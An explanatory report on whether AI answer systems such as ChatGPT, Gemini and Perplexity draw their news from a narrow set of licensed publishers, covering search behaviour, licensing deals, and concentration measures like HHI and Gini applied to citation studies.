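# Viewpoint diversity when AI answers draw on a handful of licensed publishers

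## How AI answers use the news, and what viewpoint diversity means

An AI answer system is a chatbot or search feature that fetches web pages and writes a single answer from them, usually with links. Examples are ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Perplexity and the AI Overviews that appear above Google's ordinary search results. When a question is about current events, the pages they fetch include a lot of journalism. A small minority of news organisations have contracts that let AI companies use their articles. Many others tell the companies' software to stay off their sites, and a large number have done neither.

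Media regulators and scholars have worried for decades about a few owners controlling most of a country's news. AI answer systems raise a similar concern, because if their answers draw mostly on a handful of publishers, people who rely on those answers may see fewer facts, arguments and positions than the press as a whole publishes. Whether that happens depends on how the systems choose and use sources, and on how one defines viewpoint diversity.

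### From a question to an answer

"What is the situation in Iran?" is a sample prompt in *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study by Medienanstalt NRW, the media regulator of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. For the study, 2,009 people in Germany questioned a chatbot about politics in spring 2026, a few weeks after war broke out in Iran.

The system first determines whether to search the web. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also force a search. It typically rewrites the question into one or more search queries. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search partner "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then send the narrower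 "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google's version, which it calls "query fan-out", might answer a question about a weedy lawn by running parallel searches on herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and prevention.

The Iran question could split in the same way into searches on the fighting, the negotiations and the price of oil. This step already shapes the range of the answer, because a search on oil prices brings up business pages and a search on civilian casualties brings up different ones. The queries can also vary by user. ChatGPT may use the user's approximate location and, if memory is on, saved facts about them, so two people who type the same words may get answers from different pages.

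The AI system next gathers candidate pages. Google draws them from its own search index. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, said that ChatGPT search uses outside search providers and content that partners deliver directly. OpenAI thanked the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp, among other publisher partners, for their feedback. Its *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing as a search engine that receives queries from business and education accounts. To be eligible for ChatGPT's results, a publisher's site has to admit OpenAI's search crawler, the program that fetches pages for those results.

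Ranking then determines which candidates influence the answer. OpenAI says only that it uses "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant and reliable information, and that it does not guarantee anyone a place. It does not list the factors, so its description leaves unclear whether a licence is one of them. Medienanstalt NRW complains that most such products disclose neither what triggers a search nor how the model selects and weights its sources.

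Finally, the model writes its text and attaches links. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, so a link is weak evidence that a given sentence came from that page. Google told website owners in *AI features* that these features can display "a wider and more diverse set of helpful links" than a classic search. That may well be true, but a linked page may contribute nothing to the paragraph that most people read.

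Readers using a search engine choose their sources from a list of results. An AI answer system chooses the sources for them, and their active role shifts to asking follow-up questions. *AI's got news for you*, from the British think tank IPPR, describes AI companies as making "invisible editorial choices" about the news.

### What a model learned and what it fetches

A language model also draws on its training, in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well. The trained model holds statistical patterns from that text, but no record of which article each pattern came from and nothing from after the training data ends. Fetching happens when a user asks a question, and retrieves particular pages that the system can link to. A licence can cover training, display in answers, or both.

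In the German study, participants chatted with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, inside an online questionnaire, once on a political topic they chose and once on an assigned one. Across both tasks, 43.3% of prompts triggered a web search. On self-chosen topics, 95.4% of prompts with a time word such as "current" or "today" triggered a search, against 60.1% of prompts without one. Topicality mattered most. Other things equal, the odds of a search were about 26 times higher for a question wholly about current events than for one about timeless background. The odds were also roughly five times higher for questions with a checkable answer.

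Most opinion questions therefore got an answer from training alone. This is a problem for viewpoint diversity because questions such as "What do you think of migration policy?" are where a range of positions matters most and where readers are least likely to get a list of sources. Follow-up questions have a milder version of the same problem. On self-chosen topics, 67.0% of opening prompts led to a search, but only 46.7% of later prompts did.

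The regulator tested a small model that was already a year old, using OpenAI's programming interface rather than the ChatGPT app. The percentages will differ in current products. The pattern is more likely to last, because a system that searches only when it seems useful will search least on questions where it finds no fact to look up. Contracts to display publishers' work in answers can affect only the parts of answers that draw on fetched pages.

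### How many people get news this way

A small but fast-growing share of people use AI chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on the institute's annual survey of online news audiences, 10% of respondents worldwide used a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called chatbots their main news source. In the same survey, 54% used social media and video networks for news, 52% used television and 51% used news organisations' own sites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

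Chatbot use for news in Germany is well below the average. According to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* (2026), 5% of German internet users had used a chatbot for news in the previous week, while 59% had watched television news and 36% had seen news on social media. The institute notes that online panels may somewhat overstate the habits of keen internet users, so the true figure for chatbots may be lower. *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2026*, the full German report by Hölig, Behre and colleagues (2026), found low use even among 18- to 24-year-olds. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) reports that chatbot use for news did not rise in Britain or the United States.

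A separate survey later in the year had a similar result. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 9% of respondents across six countries used AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. It also reports that 57% had seen or used an AI-generated answer in search results in the past week, but that figure covers searches on every subject, not just news. Google holds AI Overviews back on some news queries, especially breaking stories. In the Reuters Institute's British examples, which were searches about the Iran war, Google showed no overview for the latest developments but did show one for background questions.

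People who use chatbots for news are an unusual group. Weekly use reaches 17% in the youngest age group and 18% among the most intensive news consumers, and it is above average on the far left (16%) and the far right (15%). Most users presumably still see plenty of other news. Among users, 35% said they wanted a chatbot to compile stories from different outlets, so variety is part of the appeal for some.

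It is less clear how much the links widen what users read. In the 27 countries where the institute asked, 9% of all respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often click through from AI to the original story. Fewer than half of users therefore reported regularly opening the sources.

### Source, viewpoint and exposure diversity

The American media scholar Philip Napoli gave the field its standard vocabulary in a 1999 article, *Deconstructing the Diversity Principle*, which separated the diversity of sources, of content and of exposure. Napoli pointed out that media policy had mostly assumed that more owners would produce more varied content, and that more varied content would lead audiences to consume a wider range of it. Either assumption can be wrong. Tech Policy Press' *What is media diversity and do recommender systems have it* makes a similar distinction between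 market structure, content and individual exposure.

Source diversity is how many outlets and owners an answer or set of answers draws on, and how evenly. Viewpoint diversity, which falls under Napoli's content heading, is the range of positions, arguments and framings in what the answers say. One can be high while the other is low. An answer that draws on ten newspapers reprinting the same agency report has ten sources but only one account, and an answer can also present several views from a single newspaper whose columnists disagree.

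Exposure diversity is the range of content people actually see, as opposed to the range available to them. An AI answer may link to eight outlets and still leave the reader with only the framing of its first two sentences. Research on exposure diversity developed around recommender systems, the software that picks stories for a news feed. In *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018) asked how designers could use this software to break filter bubbles instead of creating them. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) also argues that a recommender can either open up the variety of online information or lock its users into more of the same.

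There is no neutral answer to how much exposure diversity is enough. In slides for the DMRS workshop (2018), Helberger argued that ideal diversity depends on one's theory of democracy, and that the goals of different theories can conflict. Someone who puts individual autonomy first may be content if people can find other views when they want them, while someone who thinks democracy depends on citizens answering one another's arguments will want people to see those arguments even if they did not ask for them.

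European media law also distinguishes external pluralism, which is variety between outlets, from internal pluralism, which is variety within one outlet's output. Under external pluralism, a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper may each be one-sided, but a reader can buy both. Internal pluralism is the standard Germany sets for its public broadcasters. AI answer systems blur this distinction because they may merge a dozen partisan outlets into one text, and readers then see the variety between those outlets only if the text preserves it. Readers could restore some external pluralism by comparing chatbots, but 42.7% of the German participants used only one.

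### Why more than one source helps

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for viewpoint diversity in *On Liberty* (1859). An opinion that most people reject may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is false, having to answer it reminds people why they hold their own beliefs.

Another argument comes from arithmetic and goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on juries. Suppose three sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single source. With five such sources, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

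If all three sources copy one wire report, they are either all right or all wrong, so the majority is right 70% of the time, as often as the report itself. The reader sees three links whether the sources copied the report or worked independently.

| Three sources, each right 70% of the time | Majority is right | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78.4% | 92.7% |
| Two copy one wire report, one is independent | 70% | 84.5% |
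| All three copy one wire report | 70% | 70% |

The last column matters most for AI answers, since models don't take votes and readers mostly notice whether the linked sources agree. Agreement is strong evidence when the sources are independent, but copies add no evidence beyond the original. In the middle row, the one independent source can never outvote the pair, but it is still useful because it disagrees with them 42% of the time, and each disagreement means at least one source is wrong.

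This kind of copying is ordinary in journalism, as newspapers everywhere buy reports from the large agencies. The media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen notes in *Politicians are increasingly intense use of genAI* that the three biggest, AFP, the Associated Press and Reuters, all have at least one deal with an AI company. Agency reporting is generally careful, which raises the 70% but does not increase independence.

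### Where the ideal runs out

The arithmetic applies to questions with a right answer. Whether a country should admit more migrants is partly a question of values. For questions like this, the reasons to include a variety of views are fairness to the people who hold each one and the reader's freedom to choose between them.

Variety can also mislead through false balance, which means giving two positions equal space when the evidence heavily favours one. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. In 53% of the sampled articles, the papers gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to natural variation, long after climate scientists had largely agreed that human activity was contributing. A measure that only counted viewpoints would have given that coverage a high score.

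Adding unreliable sources can leave a reader worse off than relying on a single, more reliable one. If one source is right 70% of the time and two independent sources are each right 40% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 49.6% of the time. The two added sources improve on the single source only if each is right more than about 60% of the time.

The material AI systems can fetch most easily isn't always journalism. Nielsen points out that public relations professionals outnumber reporters by 6.4 to 1 in the United States and that their clients pay to have their version appear in AI answers, while many publishers block AI crawlers. Nielsen considers some non-journalistic material useful, including what public bodies such as NASA and the World Bank supply. But an answer that replaced two newspapers with five corporate press pages would score higher on a simple count of sources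 while leaving most readers less informed.

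## What publishers sell to AI companies, and who has no deal

A contract between a news publisher and an AI company usually covers several things. The publisher may sell its archive for training models. It may grant a display licence, which lets the company quote, summarise and link to its articles in answers. It may also supply a live feed of new articles. In return, the publisher gets money, links back to its site, the use of the AI company's technology, or some mix of these.

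### From archives to live articles

OpenAI's December 2023 agreement with Axel Springer, the German owner of Die Welt and Politico, and its June 2024 agreement with Time explicitly allowed training. The Guardian's announcement in February 2025 did not mention training, and The Washington Post's in April 2025 mentioned only summaries, quotes and links in ChatGPT. In Digiday's *What The Washington Post's deal with OpenAI says about the future*, the licensing lawyer Aaron Rubin suggested that because AI companies are defending lawsuits over articles they scraped in the past, paying for training now could look like an admission that they should have paid all along. They also need training material less than they need today's news. A press release can omit rights that the contract grants, so the shift may be smaller than the wording suggests.

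Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine company's licensing business, has logged public AI deals since 2023. In Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), Kelly counted two deals for live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026. Kelly said in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that training is still the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50% of deals.

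OpenAI has live access to its publisher partners' content through "a direct feed," a spokesperson told Digiday, adding that ChatGPT uses it to display summaries, quotes and links. Pages from other publishers reach ChatGPT only if a search provider or OpenAI's crawler finds them. Partners' content could therefore reach ChatGPT faster and more completely, even if the ranking software treated every page alike. The spokesperson also said that further training makes answers about partners' content more accurate.

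Some publishers sell much less. Reuters licenses only its text archive and keeps back live feeds, pictures and video, according to Playwire's *Reuters' AI Licensing Strategy*. Steve Hasker, who runs its parent company Thomson Reuters, prefers short contracts because they force the buyer to renegotiate, and has complained that chatbots show Reuters' breaking news without payment. Anthropic's first agreement with a news publisher, which Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, is narrower still. It let the chatbot Claude show the Associated Press's election results, with credit, on the night of the November 2026 American midterms, according to IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026). Anthropic had previously refused such deals, arguing that fair use, an exception in American copyright law, allowed it to crawl publishers' sites.

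### Fixed fees and payment by use

Most of the publicly known money is paid as fixed fees. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, according to Press Gazette, when OpenAI was offering other publishers between $1 million and $5 million a year. Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). Meta has a three-year contract with News Corp worth up to $50 million a year, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). An executive at the magazine group People Inc. described its Meta contract as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal".

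Other contracts pay by use. Reach, which owns the British Mirror and Express, has a usage-based agreement covering Amazon's Nova model and its Alexa assistant. Perplexity shared advertising revenue with publishers from late 2024 but has since removed advertising from its platform. OpenAI has begun testing adverts in ChatGPT, and its head of media partnerships, Varun Shetty, said in June 2026 that it had no current plan to share the revenue with publishers (Tobitt, 2026, *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers*).

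Flat fees and payment by use can affect an AI company's choice of sources in different ways. Once a company has paid a flat fee, using another article from that publisher costs nothing extra, which gives the company a mild reason to favor publishers it has already paid. Under payment by use, each additional article adds to the bill. No public contract shows whether these costs influence ranking.

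### The 2024 offer of priority placement

In May 2024 the trade magazine Adweek reported on a leaked sales presentation for OpenAI's Preferred Publisher Program. The programme offered publishers priority placement and financial incentives in exchange for content, according to Best of AI's *Leaked Deck Reveals How OpenAI Is Pitching Publisher Partnerships* (2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI thinks it knows what media is "high quality"* reports that payments would depend on the number of views, and that partners' work would appear in formats such as inline quotes and links that open when the reader hovers over them. Only publishers that OpenAI considered high-quality could join.

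An OpenAI spokesperson told Adweek that the company had held productive conversations with many publishers, but that the presentation was outdated and contained "a number of mischaracterizations". It dates from before ChatGPT search launched in October 2024, so it is decent evidence of what OpenAI was willing to discuss with publishers but poor evidence of how ChatGPT ranks pages today. OpenAI now says it doesn't guarantee anyone a place. Only data on ChatGPT's answers can show whether partners do better.

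### Why the counts differ

OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) found 91 confirmed deals between AI companies and news publishers up to 28 July 2026, and matched them to 314 web domains. The two firms have a commercial interest because they sell AI search monitoring and public relations software, but they cite a public source for each deal.

Kelly also counted 91 deals in June 2026, but the match is a coincidence. That list included music, images, Reddit and Wikipedia, and only 48 of the deals involved news. By September it had reached 99, including a contract between OpenAI and the review site Yelp. Logue's *AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (2026) recorded more than 90 deals drawn from professional information markets, and Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) listed just over 40 publisher deals in late November. *Platforms and Publishers* (2025) had already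 listed 100 deals covering 704 news brands in February 2025.

Intermediaries also make deals harder to count. Factiva, the research database of News Corp's subsidiary Dow Jones, has negotiated AI usage agreements with nearly 4,000 publishers, according to Nieman Lab's *Dow Jones negotiates AI usage agreements with nearly 4,000 news publishers* (2024). One could count these as thousands of deals or as a single product for business customers. FT Strategies lists 48 relationships between publishers and technology companies, but some are older arrangements for Google News Showcase, which pays publishers for panels of selected stories.

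Some deals are never announced. JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, which would mean 4,550 to 9,100 beyond the 91 on Kelly's list. This is one insider's guess and covers every kind of content, but it is a good reason not to assume that a publisher without a public deal has no deal.

The number of separate publishers matters more for viewpoint diversity than the number of contracts. The publisher count is smaller than any of these totals because nearly all the big groups have signed with several AI companies.

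### Who has signed with whom

The table below combines Press Gazette's list of deals as of May 2026 with FT Strategies' list. It names the better-known partners and is not complete.

| AI company | Some of its news partners |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Associated Press, Axel Springer, Le Monde, Prisa (El País), Financial Times, News Corp, The Atlantic, Condé Nast, Hearst, Time, Axios, Guardian, Schibsted, Washington Post |
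| Google | Associated Press, Guardian, Washington Post, Financial Times |
| Microsoft | Associated Press, Axel Springer, Financial Times, Reuters, Hearst Magazines, USA Today, People Inc. |
| Meta | Reuters, CNN, Fox News, USA Today, People Inc., News Corp, Le Monde, Le Figaro, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Prisa |
| Amazon | New York Times, Condé Nast, Hearst, Reach |
| Perplexity | Time, Der Spiegel, Fortune, Texas Tribune, Independent, Los Angeles Times, Lee Enterprises, Le Monde, Prisa, Gannett (USA Today) |

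Le Monde and Prisa each have deals with three AI companies, and the Associated Press has deals with three besides Anthropic. A reader who switches chatbots for a second opinion may therefore get answers that draw on the same licensed publishers.

### Countries, languages and politics

Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, said that most publishers in the audience had no deal and might never have one, Tobitt reports. Shetty replied that OpenAI chose its partners for ChatGPT search by looking at its priority markets, where many people already used ChatGPT, and seeking "at least a few trusted quality publishers" in each. Meta's deals have spread to new countries as it takes its assistant Muse beyond the United States.

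These deals give English-language readers a fair spread of mainstream opinion. OpenAI has deals with the left-leaning Guardian and with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and the London Times, and Meta signed CNN and Fox News in the same month. Where OpenAI has only one partner in a country, its choice of partner in effect sets a political leaning. Press Gazette lists one OpenAI partner each in Germany (the conservative Axel Springer), France (the centre-left Le Monde) and Spain (Prisa, whose El País is also centre-left). If ChatGPT relied mainly on its partners, German and French users would get news with different political leanings. Meta partly avoids this in France, where it has deals with both Le Monde and the conservative Le Figaro.

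Every news organisation that Press Gazette names among the signatories is headquartered in North America or Western Europe. Media and the Machine adds two OpenAI partners in Brazil, Grupo Folha and Grupo UOL. Citations are even more concentrated than contracts. OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that in June 2026, across seven AI search products, 88.7% of citations to licensed publishers went to English-language publications and 73.0% went to North American ones. Five media groups received 69%. These shares depend partly on the questions people ask, so they don't measure how AI companies distribute their contracts.

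### Who is missing

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) divides the market into direct deals with well-known brands, a middle layer of marketplaces and other intermediaries, and a long tail of publishers that is "effectively absent". The long tail includes local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and indigenous media, publishers in languages other than English, and specialist outlets. The commentary, which argues for regulation, also cites a European Parliament study warning that selective voluntary deals produce biased and incomplete datasets.

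Local news is slightly better represented than "effectively absent" suggests. Perplexity has signed deals with the Texas Tribune, a non-profit, and Lee Enterprises, a chain of American local papers. Gannett and Reach also own many regional titles. But local papers are mostly included because a chain owns them. An independent weekly, or the only paper in a minority language, has no parent company to negotiate for it.

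The specialist press also largely lacks licensing deals. OtterlyAI and PressRanger examined citations in AI answers about 16 American industries during one week in August 2026. Licensed publishers received 54.7% of the citations to mainstream outlets and 17.2% of those to niche and trade outlets. Trade outlets still received about three quarters of all news citations in the sample, so publishers can appear in answers without a contract.

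Some publishers have no deal because they sought one and failed to get it. DPCMO, which represents Danish publishers, sued OpenAI in February 2026. It says the company had declined meaningful negotiations and then refused to meet a mediator appointed by the Danish government. CNN sued Perplexity after talks broke down. Others sued OpenAI early, including The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet, three small left-leaning American outlets, and a coalition of Canada's main news organisations. Publishers without deals therefore include some with a lot to offer, and they lack deals for quite different reasons.

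### Why the list stays short

Negotiating a contract is expensive, and not much cheaper for a small publisher than for a large one. The Reuters Institute describes the problem as a few AI developers having to sign hundreds of thousands of separate deals. Suppose one contract costs a small newspaper $20,000 in lawyers' and managers' time. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) puts the lowest marketplace rate at a tenth of a cent a page. At that rate, AI systems would have to fetch the newspaper's pages 20 million times to cover the cost of the contract. News Corp's $50 million from Meta would equal 50 billion fetches at the same rate.

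Large publishers can also sue. Brookings notes that publishers with direct deals tend to be the most able to do so, and Kelly thinks OpenAI buys licences partly to reduce its legal risk. Litigation and licensing often go together. The New York Times sued OpenAI and licensed its work to Amazon, and News Corp has contracts with OpenAI and Meta while its case against Perplexity continues. The Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI in August 2025, and by June 2026 its parent, Grupo Folha, was among the OpenAI partners in Media and the Machine's sources. That sequence does not prove that the suit produced the deal, but it suggests that a publisher able to pay for a lawsuit has bargaining power that a village newspaper lacks. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are the worst placed, since large ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want chatbots to mention them at all.

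Of the reasons publishers lack deals, the one that most reduces diversity may be that AI companies need few outlets covering the same news. A chatbot can answer a question about yesterday's budget from one reliable account. A second newspaper's account adds little if it reports the same figures, which copyright does not protect. The second newspaper may also explain who loses from the budget or why the opposition voted against it, but AI companies that pay for facts have little reason to pay for that difference.

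AI companies also look for qualities unrelated to a publisher's opinions. Shetty said OpenAI wants partners that are interested in "deep strategic relationships" and will build its technology into their organisations, which favours publishers with large technology budgets. David Buttle, a publishing consultant, told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features.

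### Slower deals and metered payment in autumn 2026

Several people in the industry think the period of large contracts is ending. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) cites a publishing executive who said talks with AI companies had nearly stopped, and the consultant Katya Gorchinskaya, who considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed.

The public record is more mixed. Kelly's list grew by eight between June and September, roughly the pace of 2024, though not all of the additions were news. The Anthropic agreement and Davies's report of Condé Nast's multi-year deal with Meta followed in November. *Pay Us for Our Content*, a newsletter by White (2026), also carried a Belgian report of a secret €40 million deal between Google and the publisher Mediahuis. These are all large organisations, so both accounts may be right if the biggest publishers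 can still sign deals while smaller ones are no longer getting closer to one.

Payment for publishers without a deal is becoming metered. Early schemes, called pay per crawl, charged an AI company each time its software fetched a page. Under pay per use, the publisher earns money only when its page contributes to an answer. Pachal reports that Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, switched from pay per crawl to pay per use in July 2026. Southern (2026) notes in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* that Cloudflare's scheme relies on buyers to report their own use.

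Microsoft runs a Publisher Content Marketplace, where companies can license publishers' articles for their AI products and pay according to use. This could spare small publishers the cost of separate contracts, though the news partners that Press Gazette and FT Strategies list for Microsoft are all large organisations. Brookings objects that Microsoft and Google now own both the AI products that take readers away from publishers and the schemes that compensate those publishers. Publishers can also license their work collectively. In November, Yahoo became the first company to buy a licence from the new Internet Licensing Collective, as Guaglione (2026) reported in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*.

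A publisher's earnings depend a good deal on whether AI companies pay per crawl or per use. Pachal cites research by the firm AirOps on more than 548,000 pages, in which ChatGPT cited roughly 15% of the pages it fetched. At the same price per page, a publisher would earn about a seventh as much from pay per use as from pay per crawl. Pages that ChatGPT reads but does not cite can still shape its answers, and pay per use may earn their publishers nothing.

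Google's "AI contribution pilot" has reached smaller publishers than the big contracts did. Davies and Guaglione (2026) found in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google has approached at least dozens of publishers, and that the program has appealed more to small and mid-sized ones than to large ones. Google pays when it judges that an article contributed significantly to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode, its conversational search feature. Publishers can leave at any time. They see a monthly total, but not which articles earned it or how Google calculated it.

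## How concentrated the sources of AI answers are

Outsiders cannot see which articles shaped an AI answer, but they can count the links it displays, and several research teams have done so since 2025. Nearly all found that a few outlets get a large share of the links. The size of that share depends on the questions the teams asked, what they counted and what they compared the result with.

### Citation share, HHI and Gini

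The simplest measure is citation share, the percentage of news links in a set of answers that go to one outlet. If 148 of 400 news links lead to the same newspaper, its citation share is 37%.

One outlet's share leaves out how the remaining links are spread. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use when they examine mergers, combines all the shares by squaring each one and adding up the squares:

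HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first outlet's share in percent, s₂ the second's, and so on for all n outlets. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. One outlet with 40% adds 1,600 points to the index, while ten outlets with 4% each add 160 points in total.

The index is easier to picture as an effective number of sources (10,000 ÷ HHI), the number of equally cited outlets that would produce the same HHI.

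In an invented set of answers, seven outlets have shares of 37, 20, 15, 10, 8, 5 and 5%. The squares are 1,369, 400, 225, 100, 64, 25 and 25, which sum to an HHI of 2,208. The effective number is 4.5, so the seven outlets are about as concentrated as four or five equal ones. If the outlets with 20% and 8% belong to the same owner, counting by owner combines them into one share of 28%, which raises the HHI to 2,528 and lowers the effective number to 4.0. Merging two shares always adds twice their product to the index, here 2 × 20 × 8 = 320.

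The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, measures how unequally the links are spread:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of links to outlet i and x̄ is the average per outlet. The formula adds up the differences in link counts between all pairs of outlets and scales the total, so that 0 means every outlet gets the same number of links and a value near 1 means one outlet gets almost all of them. The seven outlets have a Gini coefficient of 0.38.

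| Invented case | HHI | Effective sources | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven outlets with 37, 20, 15, 10, 8, 5 and 5% | 2,208 | 4.5 | 0.38 |
| Same, but the 20% and 8% outlets have one owner | 2,528 | 4.0 | 0.39 |
| Same, but five outlets with 1% each replace one 5% outlet | 2,188 | 4.6 | 0.59 |
| Same, plus 13 outlets that get no links | 2,208 | 4.5 | 0.78 |

The Gini index can rise when variety rises. Replacing one 5% outlet with five smaller ones gives readers more sources and slightly lowers the HHI, but the Gini jumps to 0.59 because there are now more small outlets to compare with the big one. Outlets that get no links, such as a newspaper that AI systems ignore completely, never change the HHI. They change the Gini only if the researcher includes them in the list, and the size of the change depends on how many are included.

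### One brand with a third of the links

The best-known British figures come from a test by the think tank IPPR, described in *Revealed* (2026). IPPR's researchers put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, with personalisation switched off, and analysed more than 2,500 links. Google produced an overview for only 61 of the queries. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, adds that the test ran in October and November 2025, and that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the queries, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport. The researchers counted only links in the text of an answer, because links listed underneath may not have influenced it, and counted a repeated link only once.

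Journalism made up 40% of the sources and government websites 23%. On average, a single brand received 34% of a tool's news links and was four times as prominent as the next brand.

| Tool | Most-cited news brand | Its share of news links | Share of answers that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 53% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |
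| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 58% |

The last two columns show that, of all the tools, ChatGPT gave its most-cited brand the smallest share of links but cited it in the largest share of answers. This is possible because an answer may link to several outlets. If every answer links once each to the Guardian and three other newspapers, the Guardian appears in 100% of answers but gets 25% of the links. The share of answers is the better guide to which outlet a reader who asks one question is likely to see, while the share of links is more useful to a publisher that wants to know how many of the links go to other outlets.

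The BBC, which IPPR describes as the country's most popular and trusted news outlet, did not appear in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers. The BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its articles, which explains at least part of its absence. The Daily Mail was also absent from ChatGPT's answers, while the Telegraph appeared in 4% of them, GB News in 3% and the Sun in 1%. An HHI does not reflect which outlets are included or left out, because it is calculated only from the size of each source's share.

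OpenAI replied, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, that ChatGPT searches a broad range of public sources relevant to the question, and that it respects the wishes of publishers like the BBC. The first claim does not contradict the test, because a system can draw on a broad range of sources and still use the same newspaper in most of its answers.

IPPR called this a small-scale experiment. If 40% of 2,500 links went to news outlets, each tool produced roughly 250 news links, with fewer from AI Overviews. With 250 links, a share of 34% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The error is larger in practice because links in the same answer are not independent. The gap between ChatGPT's 27% and Perplexity's 31% could be chance, but the gap between 27% and 41% probably isn't. The researchers also noted that the sources can "change overnight".

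### Comparing the tools with older media

Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, calculated HHI figures for each tool from IPPR's shares and compared them with figures that Nielsen and Richard Fletcher had calculated from British data for 2017. The older figures cover online news that people reached directly, through search engines, through news aggregators and through social media, as well as television viewing and the circulation of weekly print newspapers.

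All four AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these, including direct visits to news sites, which had been the most concentrated form of online access in 2017, well ahead of search and social media. Nielsen puts the AI tools' scores at about 2,000, the usual threshold for a highly concentrated market. The shares in IPPR's test make this plausible for at least one tool. The BBC's 41% of news links in AI Overviews contributes 1,681 points by itself. The Guardian's 27% in ChatGPT contributes only 729, so ChatGPT's score depends much more on how the other links are spread.

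Nielsen warns that the two datasets are not directly comparable. Software tracked what people in Britain read online in 2017, whereas IPPR's researchers sent machine-written queries and counted what came back. Nobody knows how many people would have asked those questions. The 2017 data weight each outlet by actual visits, including repeat visits by the same person, while IPPR's data weight every query equally. The datasets are also eight years apart, so part of the difference could reflect changes in the news market.

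Nielsen used only the ten most-cited brands for each tool. If the ten shares are percentages of all news links, leaving out the small outlets barely lowers the HHI, because their squared shares are tiny. But treating the ten as the whole market, so that their shares add up to 100%, can raise the index a lot. The effect is easiest to see in a larger dataset on OpenAI's models.

### Questions from real users

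*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) uses real users' questions from AI Search Arena, a website where a user puts a question to two AI models and chooses the better answer. Between March and May 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 links, of which 32,865, or 9%, led to news outlets.

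Reuters received 22.8% of the news links from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press received 12.2%. The most-linked outlet received only 4.3% in Google's models (indiatimes.com) and 3.2% in Perplexity's (the BBC). Yang did not calculate the HHI, but it can be estimated from the published shares of the top 20 outlets, since no other outlet can have a larger share than the twentieth.

| Models from | News outlets cited | Top 20 outlets' share | Gini | Estimated HHI |
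|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 707 | 67.3% | 0.83 | about 800 |
| Google | 881 | 31.9% | 0.69 | under 130 |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | 28.5% | 0.77 | under 110 |

Perplexity is more concentrated than Google by the Gini index but less concentrated by the top-20 share. Yang explains that Perplexity's models cited many more outlets, most of them once or twice, and this long tail raises the Gini just as the five 1% outlets do in the invented case. The top-20 share and the HHI are better measures here of how narrow the sources are, because a reader loses nothing when Perplexity also cites several hundred obscure sites.

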